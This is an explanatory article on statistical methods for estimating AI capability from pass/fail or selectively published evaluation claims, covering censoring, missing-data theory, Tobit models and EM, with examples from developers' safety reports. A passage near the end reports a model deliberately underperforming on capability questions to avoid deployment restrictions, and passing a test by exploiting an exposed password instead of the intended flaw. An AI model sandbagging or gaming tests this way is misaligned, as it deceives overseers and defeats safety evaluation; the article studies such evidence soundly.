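# Estimating AI model capability from threshold-only and selectively published evaluation results

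## What a threshold-only result reveals about a model's score

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks, marking each attempt and combining the marks into a score, such as the percentage of programming problems solved. Developers often withhold the score and announce only that a model passed, or that it stayed below a level of ability they consider dangerous. They may also publish nothing about the other models they tested. Estimating capability from such announcements is a problem of incomplete data, which statisticians have long dealt with in medicine, psychology and ecology. How well their methods work here depends on what the developer released and why it withheld the rest.

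### From a score to a verdict

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, describes evaluation data as a table with one row per model and one column per task. Each cell holds a success or failure, a partial mark between 0 and 1, or nothing if nobody ran that model on that task. A model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) is usually the average of its row.

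*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) starts from an equation that psychologists use for human tests: observed score = true score + measurement error. The classical theory assumes that the error averages zero over repeated tests and is unrelated to the true score. Near a cut-off, even a small error can change whether a model passes. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a model with a true score of 58 will reach a cut-off of 60 in about one test out of four.

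Jo and Wilson doubt that the error in AI tests averages out. They compared seven small open models' results on eight tasks with their results on reworded versions of the same questions. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording systematically raised or lowered the score, by as much as 15 percentage points. Repeating a test with the same wording would not remove this error.

A *latent score* is the number that a publisher summarised but did not state, either the test result or the ability behind it. The publisher compares this score with a *threshold* to reach a verdict. A *pass* is a result at or above the threshold. A *clearance* is a report that a model stayed below a danger threshold. People often call a clearance a pass as well, and a reader who confuses the two will put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

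If the threshold is 60, a model that scored 61 gets the same result as one that scored 95 and the opposite result from one that scored 59. Stanford AIMS Lab's data collection includes results from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, both as raw scores and as labels for whether each entry beat the median. Readers can work out the labels from the raw scores, but not the raw scores from the labels.

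Threshold-only results also make it harder to compare tests, and substituting the threshold for every unseen score is a poor fix because it can distort the correlation between them. Barchard and Russell (2023), in *Distorted correlations among censored data*, considered two normally distributed scores with a correlation of −1. If an instrument records every value in the lower half of each distribution as the cut-off value, the correlation shrinks to −0.467. The same treatment leaves a perfect positive correlation unchanged, so the distortion depends on the direction of the correlation.

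### Censored, truncated and missing scores

A result is *censored* when readers know it exists but see only a bound or an interval. A right-censored result gives only a lower bound, as when a developer states that a model scored "at least 60". A left-censored result gives only an upper bound. For example, if a developer clears a model at a danger threshold of 20, its score could be anything under 20. An interval-censored result gives both bounds, as when a developer rates a model "medium" and defines medium as 50 to 60. *What are censored data?* treats all three as intervals, some with an infinite endpoint.

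A *truncated sample* carries less information than a censored one because results on one side of the threshold are absent and uncounted. An example is a leaderboard that lists only models scoring above 60 and doesn't report how many were excluded. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* (Henrich and Klauer, 2026) makes the same distinction for experiments in which people must respond before a deadline. The data are censored if the researchers count the late responses, and truncated if they discard those trials without counting them.

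A score can also be missing for a listed model. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems that grows over time, covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the model-problem pairs have a result because its developers ran older models on earlier, shorter versions of the set. *Handling Missingness and Censoring in Dirichlet Mixture Models* (2026) points out that a missing value is a trivial case of censoring, with bounds that exclude nothing.

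These distinctions matter because each kind of result enters the calculation differently. The *likelihood* is the probability of the published data under a given set of parameter values, such as a mean and a standard deviation, and the analyst looks for the values that make it large. Write f(y) for the density of latent scores at y (the height of the bell curve there) and F(c) for the share of scores below c. Each result then multiplies the likelihood by one factor:

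- an exact score y: f(y)
- a score known only to be at least c: 1 − F(c)
- a score known only to be below c: F(c)
- a score known to lie between a and b: F(b) − F(a)
- an exact score y in a sample without any scores below c: f(y) / (1 − F(c))
- a missing score: 1

The truncated case requires the division because scores below c had no chance of appearing. Using a factor of 1 for a missing score requires an assumption about why the score is missing.

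### Why the reason for a gap matters

The running example is an invented group of 200 AI models whose latent scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10. For simplicity, the scores contain no measurement error. The two thresholds are 50 and 60. The counts, rounded to total 200, are 62 models above 60, 76 between the thresholds and 62 below 50. The 62 models above 60 have an average score of about 66.4.

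Suppose first that the publisher tosses a coin for each model and publishes the score if the coin lands heads. Scores are then *missing completely at random*, and the published average will differ from 55 only by chance.

Now suppose that the newer half of the models averages 60 and the older half 50, and that the publisher releases every newer score and a random half of the older ones. The 150 published scores average about 56.7, above the true average of 55. But the published scores within each half are representative, so an analysis that accounts for each model's age can recover the true average. The unpublished scores are called *missing at random*, a confusing term that means whether a score is missing depends only on things the analyst can see.

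If the publisher withholds every score below 60 because it is below 60, the scores are *missing not at random*. The published average is then 66.4, which is more than eleven points too high. Knowing the models' ages does not correct this error.

The theory goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The threefold scheme is a later reorganization of his work. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random" and used a related condition, "observed at random". Rubin defined data as missing at random if, given the observed data, the probability of the actual pattern of gaps would be the same whatever the hidden values were.

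It takes one line of algebra to see why this is enough. Let θ stand for the parameters of the scores and φ for the parameters of the publication process, and let g be the probability of the pattern of gaps m. The full likelihood adds up, over every possible value of the hidden scores, the product f(y; θ) × g(m | y; φ). If g does not change with the hidden scores, it comes out of the sum:

full likelihood = g(m | observed scores; φ) × [sum over hidden scores of f(y; θ)]

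The bracketed term is what an analyst who ignored publication would have written. The factor in front does not involve θ, so it cannot shift the estimate. Rubin also requires θ and φ to be "distinct", meaning that the value of one does not restrict the other. A publisher who released a larger share of results in years when the whole field did well would violate this condition, because the share published would then carry information about the mean.

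When scores are missing not at random, g stays inside the sum and the analyst has to model it. But if the publisher withholds exactly the scores below 60, and readers know both this rule and the number of models tested, the sum for each withheld score is F(60), the same factor as for a score known to be below 60. Recording that bound instead of a blank therefore turns a withheld score from one that is missing not at random into an ordinary left-censored result.

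Statisticians call this *coarsened data*, meaning that one sees only a set of values containing the true one. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) credits Heitjan and Rubin (1991) with the framework that treats rounding, grouping, censoring and missingness as forms of coarsening. Here too, the reporting process can be ignored only if every score in the reported set had the same chance of producing that report. A threshold fixed in advance meets this condition, but the condition fails if a developer sees the score first and then announces the highest round number below it, because a score of 95 would never have led to the announcement "above 60".

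A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab lists four common reasons for gaps in AI evaluation data: older models are tested on fewer tasks, expensive models are run on fewer benchmarks, some tests need local access that closed models do not allow, and people skip tests on which they expect a model to do badly. The chapter concludes that all four violate the missing-at-random assumption, but this is too strong under Rubin's definition, because a gap that depends only on a model's release date is missing at random once the analysis includes that date. Tests skipped because of an expected bad result are harder to handle, since the expectation may rest on private trial runs that outsiders cannot include in their analysis.

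The definition is also open to dispute, even when no values are missing. Seaman and colleagues recount a disagreement between the statisticians Heitjan and Diggle over a complete dataset in which each value could have been missing, with a probability that depended on the value itself. Heitjan called the data missing at random because no values were actually missing. Diggle disagreed because other samples from the same process would have had missing values. Heitjan's weaker condition is enough for inference based on the likelihood of the observed data, but claims about how often a confidence interval would contain the true value over repeated samples require the condition to hold for every pattern of missing values that could have arisen.

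Neither version shows that the assumption is true. Seaman and colleagues stress that ignorability, in Rubin's sense, is a property of the model the analyst assumes for the missing data. Showing that real publishers behave as that model assumes requires separate evidence.

### Four ways to publish the same results

Of the 200 invented models, 62 pass a single threshold at 60 and 138 fail. The table lists four things a publisher could do with the results.

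| What the publisher releases | What a reader has | What it identifies about the group | What it identifies about one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 200 numbers | Mean and standard deviation, whatever the shape of the distribution | Its score |
| Exact scores for passes, plus a count of failures | 62 numbers and the count 138 | Mean and standard deviation, if the scores are normal | Its score if it passed; otherwise only that it is below 60 |
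| Pass or fail labels for all | 62 passes and 138 failures | The distance from mean to threshold, in standard deviations; the mean itself only if the standard deviation is known | Which side of 60 it is on |
| Labels for passes only, number tested unknown | 62 passes | Nothing about the mean | That a named model is at or above 60 |

With exact scores for the passes but only a count of the failures, the estimated group mean depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The published scores fix the upper part of the curve, and the assumption supplies the rest. Without it, on a scale from 0 to 100, the 138 failures could average anything from 0 to just under 60, and the group mean could lie anywhere between about 21 and 62.

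When only labels are available, the only usable number is the pass rate of 31%. If scores are normally distributed, the mean is about 0.5 standard deviations below the threshold. The mean is then 55 if the standard deviation is 10, 57.5 if it is 5, and about 50 if it is 20. Labels for more models would make the pass rate more precise but would not help determine which of these means is correct.

If only passes are published (*pass-only publication*), however, the probability that a published label reads "pass" is 1 whether the group mean is 30, 55 or 80. The likelihood of 62 such labels is therefore also 1 for every possible mean, so it has no peak for any estimation method to find.

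The count of 62 passes would be informative if readers knew how many models were tested. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 and every pass is published. Then 62 passes out of 100 models imply a mean of about 63, while 62 out of 2,000 imply a mean of about 41. If the publisher states that it tested 200 models and released every pass, readers can infer that the other 138 failed, so they again have a pass or fail label for every model.

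Other fields have the same problem. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of machine learning from data in which only some of the positive examples are labelled, explains that such data alone cannot determine the share of positives, because a missing label may mean either that positives are rare or that few of them get labelled. The survey lists assumptions that make the share possible to estimate, but they all rely on attributes of the examples, which a bare list of passes lacks. Ecologists face a similar problem when they have records of where people saw a species but not of where people looked and found none. According to *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014), such records can show where a species is relatively common but not how abundant it is overall, however many records there are. One popular model does output an estimate of total abundance,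 but that estimate equals the number of records in the dataset.

### The mean of a group and the score of one model

A published pass is informative about the named model's score even when the likelihood for the group mean is flat. If a developer truthfully states that a named model passed at 60, that model scored at least 60, no matter how many failures the developer kept quiet about. But the reader cannot conclude anything from such announcements about the average score of all the models tested.

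It is also a mistake to treat a precise estimate of the group mean as a precise estimate of one model's score. If readers have pass or fail labels for all 200 models and know that the standard deviation is 10, they can estimate the group mean with a standard error of about 0.9 points, not much worse than the 0.7 they would get from the exact scores. With 20,000 models the standard error would fall below 0.1. Yet the best guess for any single model that passed would still be 66.4, the average of all passes, and the scores of those models would spread around it with a standard deviation of about 5. Some would be barely above 60, and one in twenty would be above 76.

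Averages like this are useful in calculations. For example, the EM algorithm uses expected values in place of hidden quantities when estimating the group mean. As an estimate of a particular model's score, 66.4 depends on the assumption that the model is a typical pass from this group, and the pass itself does not support that assumption.

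## Turning published evaluation claims into bounds

The calculations so far take each bound as given. In practice, an analyst first has to work out which bound a developer's written claim supports, and some claims that sound like passes don't support any.

### Coding a claim

Coding a claim means recording it in a fixed form that a statistical model can use. It takes seven entries:

1. *Model version:* which model the developer tested, and whether it is the one that it released.
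2. *Test:* the set of tasks, its version, and the tools the model had.
3. *Threshold:* the number or wording that the developer compared the result with, and the date of that wording.
4. *Direction:* whether the claim is "at or above" or "below".
5. *Attempts:* how many tries the model had at each task, and how the developer combined them.
6. *Measurement error:* how far the result would move if the developer repeated the test.
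7. *Interval:* the range of scores that the other entries support, which may be the whole scale.

The first two entries can change the coding, even though they look like formalities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, reports results from Cyber Range, a set of 15 scenarios in which a model attacks a simulated computer network. The results table lists GPT-5.2-Codex as solving a scenario named Leaked Token, but the text below it names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead. The printed pass rates for the two models match the table. OpenAI also patched this scenario to close an unintended way in, so an old pass and a new failure may come from different versions of the test.

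The same table has no result for GPT-5.2 Thinking on four scenarios. The printed pass rate of 47% is 7 out of 15, with the missing results counted as failures. The rate is 64% on the 11 scenarios with a result.

The way attempts are counted needs as much care, because OpenAI used a different rule for each of its three cybersecurity tests. On Cyber Range, one success in 16 trials counts as a pass. On CVE-Bench, which tests finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, the score is the average single-attempt success rate, measured over three attempts per task. On a set of hacking puzzles, the score is pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

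No fixed formula converts a single-attempt score into a score that allows several attempts per task. A model with a 15% chance of solving each task on every attempt would score about 80% with ten independent attempts, but a model that always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest would still score 15%.

Refusals also leave a range of possible scores. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deflected 30% of the questions, which OpenAI gives as the reason for an apparent dip in its score. If the published score counts refusals as failures, the model's score had it answered every question could be anywhere from the published score to 30 percentage points higher. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so it uses the upper end of this range.

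Measurement error widens the interval again. A pass at 60 means the test result was at least 60, but if the error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% lower limit for the true score is about 55.

### Zero successes in n attempts

A model that fails every attempt may still have some chance of succeeding. Suppose that it succeeds with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

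(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This rule of thumb is inaccurate for small n.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

GPT-5.3-Codex failed all 16 trials in each of three Cyber Range scenarios, but its true success rate on each could still be as high as 17%. A pass is also weak evidence, because it requires only one success in 16 trials. The 95% lower limit on the success rate after a pass is 0.3%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would pass 56% of the time, so two models with the same ability could easily get opposite labels.

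OpenAI also reports that the model solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, an attack-planning test run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI does not state how many attempts the model had, so the formula cannot be used.

An analyst who fits a full statistical model can skip the 95% limits and use the probabilities directly, which are (1 − p)^n for a failure and 1 − (1 − p)^n for a pass. Both formulas assume that the trials are independent. If the AI model lacked a necessary tool in all 16 trials, the trials amount to one observation.

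### Capability levels in safety frameworks

Many developers publish safety frameworks that name levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. A statement that a model has reached one level but not the next is an interval-censored result, provided the developer found both parts to be true.

According to a comparison of developers' tests by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks but did not reach the capability level itself, which gives both a lower and an upper bound. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it stayed below the early-warning threshold, which gives only an upper bound. Meta described testing Llama 4 for these risks but disclosed no classification, so an analyst should code the result as missing.

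Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model "as having CB-1 capabilities", which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. It supports this upper bound on the grounds that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that the decision rested mostly on the model's failures in exercises run by people, where the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. The upper bound therefore depends on how well those people drew out the model's abilities.

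The word "treats" makes the lower bound less secure. Anthropic uses similar wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it deployed with the same protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". This describes a decision about safeguards, which a developer can make either because it found the capability or because it could not rule it out.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classified as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, though it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of this. The model had passed the thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI describes excelling on them as "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

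By that logic, a model that fails any of the three tests is below High. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI described as very capable but below High, received an ordinary clearance this way. A model that passes all three may be above or below High, because the passes set lower bounds on the three test scores but no bound on where the model falls relative to the High threshold.

The distinction is easily lost when people repeat the claim. Fortune (2026) quoted both the company's caveat about definitive evidence and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'". Someone coding the classification from the post alone would record it as a pass.

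In the running example, suppose that the 200 models' scores have a measurement error with a standard deviation of 3, and that the developer clears a model as below 60 only if it measures below 55. The developer will clear 100 models and treat the other 100 as dangerous, although about 39 of those are truly below 60. An analyst who counts all 100 as having reached 60 will calculate a pass rate of 50% and estimate the group mean at 60 instead of 55.

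A precautionary label still carries some information, since weaker models do not receive it. Let a and b be the lower and upper thresholds, and let q be the chance that the developer gives the label to a model that is really below a. The likelihood factor for "treated as at level a, but not b" is then:

F(b) − F(a) + q × F(a)

This is the factor for an ordinary interval when q is 0, and it reduces to F(b), the factor for an upper bound alone, when q is 1. With thresholds of 50 and 60 and q = 0.5, about 29% of the models with the label would be below 50. In practice q is surely higher for a model at 49 than for one at 30, so a curve that rises towards the threshold would be more realistic than a constant q.

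"Cannot rule out" claims need the same treatment. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. The announcement removed any assurance that Astra was below Critical, but it did not establish a lower bound on the model's capability.

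On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provided the lower bound by stating that the model "meets" the Critical threshold. By then, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. An analyst estimating capability should replace the August entry with the September one to avoid counting the same model twice, but should keep the original August entry for any study of how often "cannot rule out" turns out to mean "reached".

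A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened systems or carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish given only a high-level goal. Because a model can qualify through one while being weak at the other, even this lower bound does not correspond to a single level of overall capability.

### Safety grades

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives chatbots one of five grades based on how often their responses violate the benchmark's standard. Three of the four boundaries between grades are multiples of a reference system's violation rate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the reference as a composite of two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, chosen because they did best on the benchmark among models of that kind.

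The last column below shows the intervals for an invented reference rate of 4%.

| Grade | Published rule | Violation rate if the reference is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 12% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 6% to 12% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 2% to 6% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 0.1% to 2% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

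As written, the rules overlap, since any system with more than 3 times the reference rate also has more than 1.5 times that rate. The intervals in the table assume that each system receives the most extreme grade it qualifies for. A better grade means a lower violation rate, so "at least Good" gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

Without the reference rate, a grade does not give an absolute range for the violation rate. If the reference rate were 1%, for example, Good would mean a violation rate of 0.5% to 1.5%. Even when the reference rate is unknown, a system graded Fair has more than three times the violation rate of one graded Very Good, as long as both grades use the same reference.

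Excellent is the only grade with an absolute boundary. To support that grade, a system would need about 3,000 responses without a violation, the number at which the zero-success formula gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the violation rate.

### What weak elicitation does to a clearance

*Elicitation* means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough attempts. Capability can be written as the test score plus a shortfall d, which is zero if elicitation was perfect and positive otherwise. A pass at 60 still gives a lower bound of 60 on capability, because d is never negative. A clearance at 60 shows only that capability is below 60 + d, which gives no upper bound unless d has a known limit.

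Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected cases in which d was large:

- Meta ran some cybersecurity tests with poor elicitation. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and it became about 0.72.
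- On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. The evaluation organisation METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6.

In the third case, two teams' scores for the same model differed by ten times as much as one team's scores for two different models. Anthropic responded that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that weaker elicitation was the reason. He accepts that there may have been a good cause for it, but objects that the company did not explain. He also notes that Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its test could not support it.

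He calls these examples "cherry-picked", and public information does not allow a systematic survey. The examples show that d can be very large, but an analyst cannot use them to estimate its usual size.

His main complaint is that companies publish results that look strong and then declare the model safe without explaining the threshold, meaning what result would have changed their minds. OpenAI cleared models partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles. It did not define "sufficiently", and its Deep Research system had solved 70% of the puzzles. When a developer publishes the score but not the threshold, the analyst should use the score and ignore the developer's conclusion about safety.

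Stein-Perlman raises a similar objection to clearing a model by comparing it with a more capable one. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, so the comparison did not clear Sonnet 4. Anthropic later placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This gives an upper bound only if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold. Sonnet 5's clearance therefore depends on Mythos 5's, and an analyst should not count the two as independent.

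More recent testing addresses part of the criticism about elicitation. OpenAI reports that Irregular, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up early. But extra attempts do not correct for a model deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about its capabilities, and that in some cases it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

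A lower bound can also fail if the model passed by getting around the task. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to detect a flaw in a server's encryption but instead recovered the password from a logging service that exposed it. After OpenAI closed this route, the model found the intended flaw, so the lower bound was valid again.

### Thresholds that are themselves uncertain

Most framework thresholds are qualitative. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. Only xAI's and Magic's policies heavily emphasize numerical benchmarks.

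Similarly worded thresholds can also use different baselines, so a model cleared under one company's policy may not be cleared under another's. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High level requires "meaningful" help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's corresponding level refers to the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds.

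*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds as capability-based, because they depend on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's threshold as outcome-based, because it depends on the additional harm expected. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, so its statement that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities does not refer to any threshold in its policy.

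To put both kinds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues model expected annual harm as the number of attacks N, times the probability P that an attack succeeds, times the harm h per success. They multiply this by an exposure factor s, which is 1 for a model on a public interface and lower if access is restricted. If B is the harm expected without AI and T is the additional harm that the threshold allows, the model reaches the threshold when:

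P = (T + B) / (s × N × h)

Only P reflects what the model can do. If the number of attacks doubles while B stays the same, the success rate needed to reach the threshold halves, even though the model hasn't changed. The paper's values for these quantities are its authors' illustrative guesses, which they want replaced with expert estimates and incident data.

Thresholds also change over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a record of policy changes, describes an earlier rewording of CB-2. The old text covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text applies only if a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification,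 but the new wording seems to set a higher bar. If so, ruling out that a model meets it gives a looser upper bound on capability, and an analyst should code the two versions as separate thresholds.

Published verdicts sometimes put bounds on a hidden threshold. OpenAI states that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High, and it uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. If the test determined the rating, the cut-off lies between the two scores. But OpenAI ran each of the 34 tasks three times, so the difference is about 3 attempts in 102, which is well within chance.

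When the position of a threshold is uncertain, the analyst can enter it as a distribution. Suppose that a verbal threshold corresponds to about 60 on the scale of the running example, with a standard deviation τ of 5. A clearance no longer excludes a model with a latent score of 63, because there is a 27% chance that the threshold is above 63. For one model drawn from a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a clearance becomes:

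Φ((60 − μ) / √(σ² + τ²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. The analyst sets the width τ by judgement, so they should try several values and report how much the answer changes.

The developer judged all 200 models against the same wording, so the threshold has one unknown position, and the analyst has to average over it once for the whole group. Multiplying this factor 200 times would treat each model as if it had its own threshold. If 138 of the 200 models are cleared and σ is known to be 10, the group mean is about 5 points below the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold's position raises the standard error of the mean from 0.9 points to about 5.1, and even 20,000 models would reduce it only to 5.

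## Estimating scores from one threshold with censored regression and EM

Once an analyst has coded each claim as an exact score, a bound or an interval, a single threshold can be enough to estimate a group's mean, provided the analyst also has a count of the failures and assumes a distribution for the scores. Standard *censored regression* assumes a normal distribution, and most of its potential problems come from that assumption.

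### The likelihood of a score, a bound and an interval

As before, μ is the group mean, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The symbol φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that value. If scores are normally distributed, the likelihood factors given earlier take the forms in the table, which also shows their values for two candidate means when σ is 10.

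| Report | Likelihood factor | If μ = 55 | If μ = 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 66 | φ((66 − μ)/σ) / σ | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| At least 60 | 1 − Φ((60 − μ)/σ) | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Below 60 | Φ((60 − μ)/σ) | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Between 50 and 60 | Φ((60 − μ)/σ) − Φ((50 − μ)/σ) | 0.38 | 0.31 |

A higher mean makes a pass more probable and a failure less probable. With 62 passes and 138 failures, the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of all 200 results, is more than a trillion times larger at a mean of 55 than at a mean of 62.

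*Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* (2026) combines densities and tail probabilities in the same way for data with a limit at each end. If every result is a bound, only the tail probabilities remain. *A latent variable model with mixed binary and continuous response variables* (Holst, Budtz-Jørgensen and Knudsen, 2015) treats this pass-or-fail case, the *probit model*, as a special case of the censored model.

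Suppose that the publisher of the running example releases exact scores for the 62 passes and a count of the 138 failures. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum:

log L = [sum over passes of log(φ((y − μ)/σ) / σ)] + 138 × log Φ((60 − μ)/σ)

The estimates of μ and σ are the values that make this sum as large as possible.

### Adding release dates: the Tobit model

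The models in a group usually differ in observable attributes, such as release date. The *Tobit model* lets the expected score depend on these attributes. For one attribute x, it replaces μ with b₀ + b₁x and leaves the rest of the likelihood unchanged.

The economist James Tobin introduced the method in 1958 to study household spending on durable goods, where many households spent nothing. Arthur Goldberger later named it "tobit" after him, by analogy with probit. The latent variable is less hypothetical for AI tests than it was for Tobin's households, which could not have negative spending. A model that failed to reach 60 does have a score, even if nobody outside the company has seen it.

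Suppose again that the newer half of the 200 models averages 60 and the older half 50. Let each half have a standard deviation of 8.7, which keeps the overall standard deviation at 10. About 50 of the newer models and 12 of the older ones then pass. From these two pass rates and the standard deviation of 8.7, the Tobit model estimates averages of about 60 and 50, so b₁ is about 10 points.

Averaging only the passing scores gives 66.9 and 64.3, a gap of 2.6 points. Recording every failure as 60 gives 63.5 and 60.5, a gap of about 3. Both methods understate the progress between the two generations by more than two-thirds, which may matter more to a forecaster than an error in the overall mean.

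The documentation for *QuantileMix* (2026), a statistical software package, warns that a Tobit coefficient describes the change in the latent mean, not in the average of the recorded values. The slopes of 10 and 3 therefore do not contradict each other, but only the slope of 10 describes capability. The documentation also notes that a successful fit does not establish that the scores are normally distributed or that the assumed censoring rule is right.

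### Filling in the failures with EM

A general-purpose optimiser can maximise the Tobit likelihood directly. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in general form in 1977, gets the same answer in steps that are easier to follow.

Start with the case in which σ is known to be 10. If the analyst could see all 200 scores, the log-likelihood would be a constant minus the sum of (y − μ)² / 2σ², and the best estimate of μ would be the plain average. For the failures, the analyst knows only that y is below 60. EM replaces each missing square with its expected value, given the failure and the current estimate of the mean:

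E[(y − μ)²] = (m − μ)² + V

Here m is the expected score of a failed model and V is the variance of the failed models' scores. Both depend on the current estimate but not on the new μ, so V doesn't affect the choice of the new μ. The best new μ is the average of the 62 known scores and 138 copies of m.

The algorithm repeats two steps:

- **E-step:** compute m = μ − σ × φ(a)/Φ(a), where a = (60 − μ)/σ and μ is the current estimate.
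- **M-step:** set the new μ to (62 × 66.4 + 138 × m) / 200.

*Asymmetric Tobit analysis for correlation estimation from censored data* (Cao and Kato, 2021) uses the same formula for m to estimate microbe concentrations too low for a laboratory to detect. The ratio φ(a)/Φ(a) is called the inverse Mills ratio.

Starting from the average of the passes, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Step | Current mean | Expected score of a failure | New mean |
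|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| 2 | 57.8 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| 3 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 55.3 |
| 4 | 55.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| 5 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 55.1 |
| 6 | 55.1 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

The estimate then stays at 55.0. The starting point does not matter here, because with σ known the likelihood has only one peak.

It may look circular to fill in scores from an estimate and then re-estimate from the filled-in scores. The reason it works is that the log-likelihood of the published data can be split into two parts:

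log L(μ) = Q(μ) − H(μ)

Q is the expected log-likelihood of the complete data, and H is the expected log-density of the hidden scores given that they failed. Both expectations use the current estimate. H is largest at the current estimate, because no other distribution gives a higher average log-density to scores drawn from the current one. A new μ therefore cannot raise H, so if it raises Q, log L rises by at least as much.

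When the regression includes release dates, the E-step gives each failure its own expected score. In the example with two halves, a newer model that failed gets 53.1 and an older one gets 48.0. The M-step then fits an ordinary regression to the completed scores.

### Estimating the spread as well

If σ is also unknown, V no longer drops out. The M-step for the variance is:

new σ² = [sum over passes of (y − μ)² + 138 × ((m − μ)² + V)] / 200

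where V = σ² × (1 − a × r − r²) and r is the inverse Mills ratio φ(a)/Φ(a). At μ = 55 and σ = 10, V is 48.6, which means that the failed models' scores have a standard deviation of 7.0 around their average of 49.9. The passes contribute 48.6 to the new variance, the distance of m from the mean contributes 17.9, and V contributes 33.5. Together they make 100, the correct variance.

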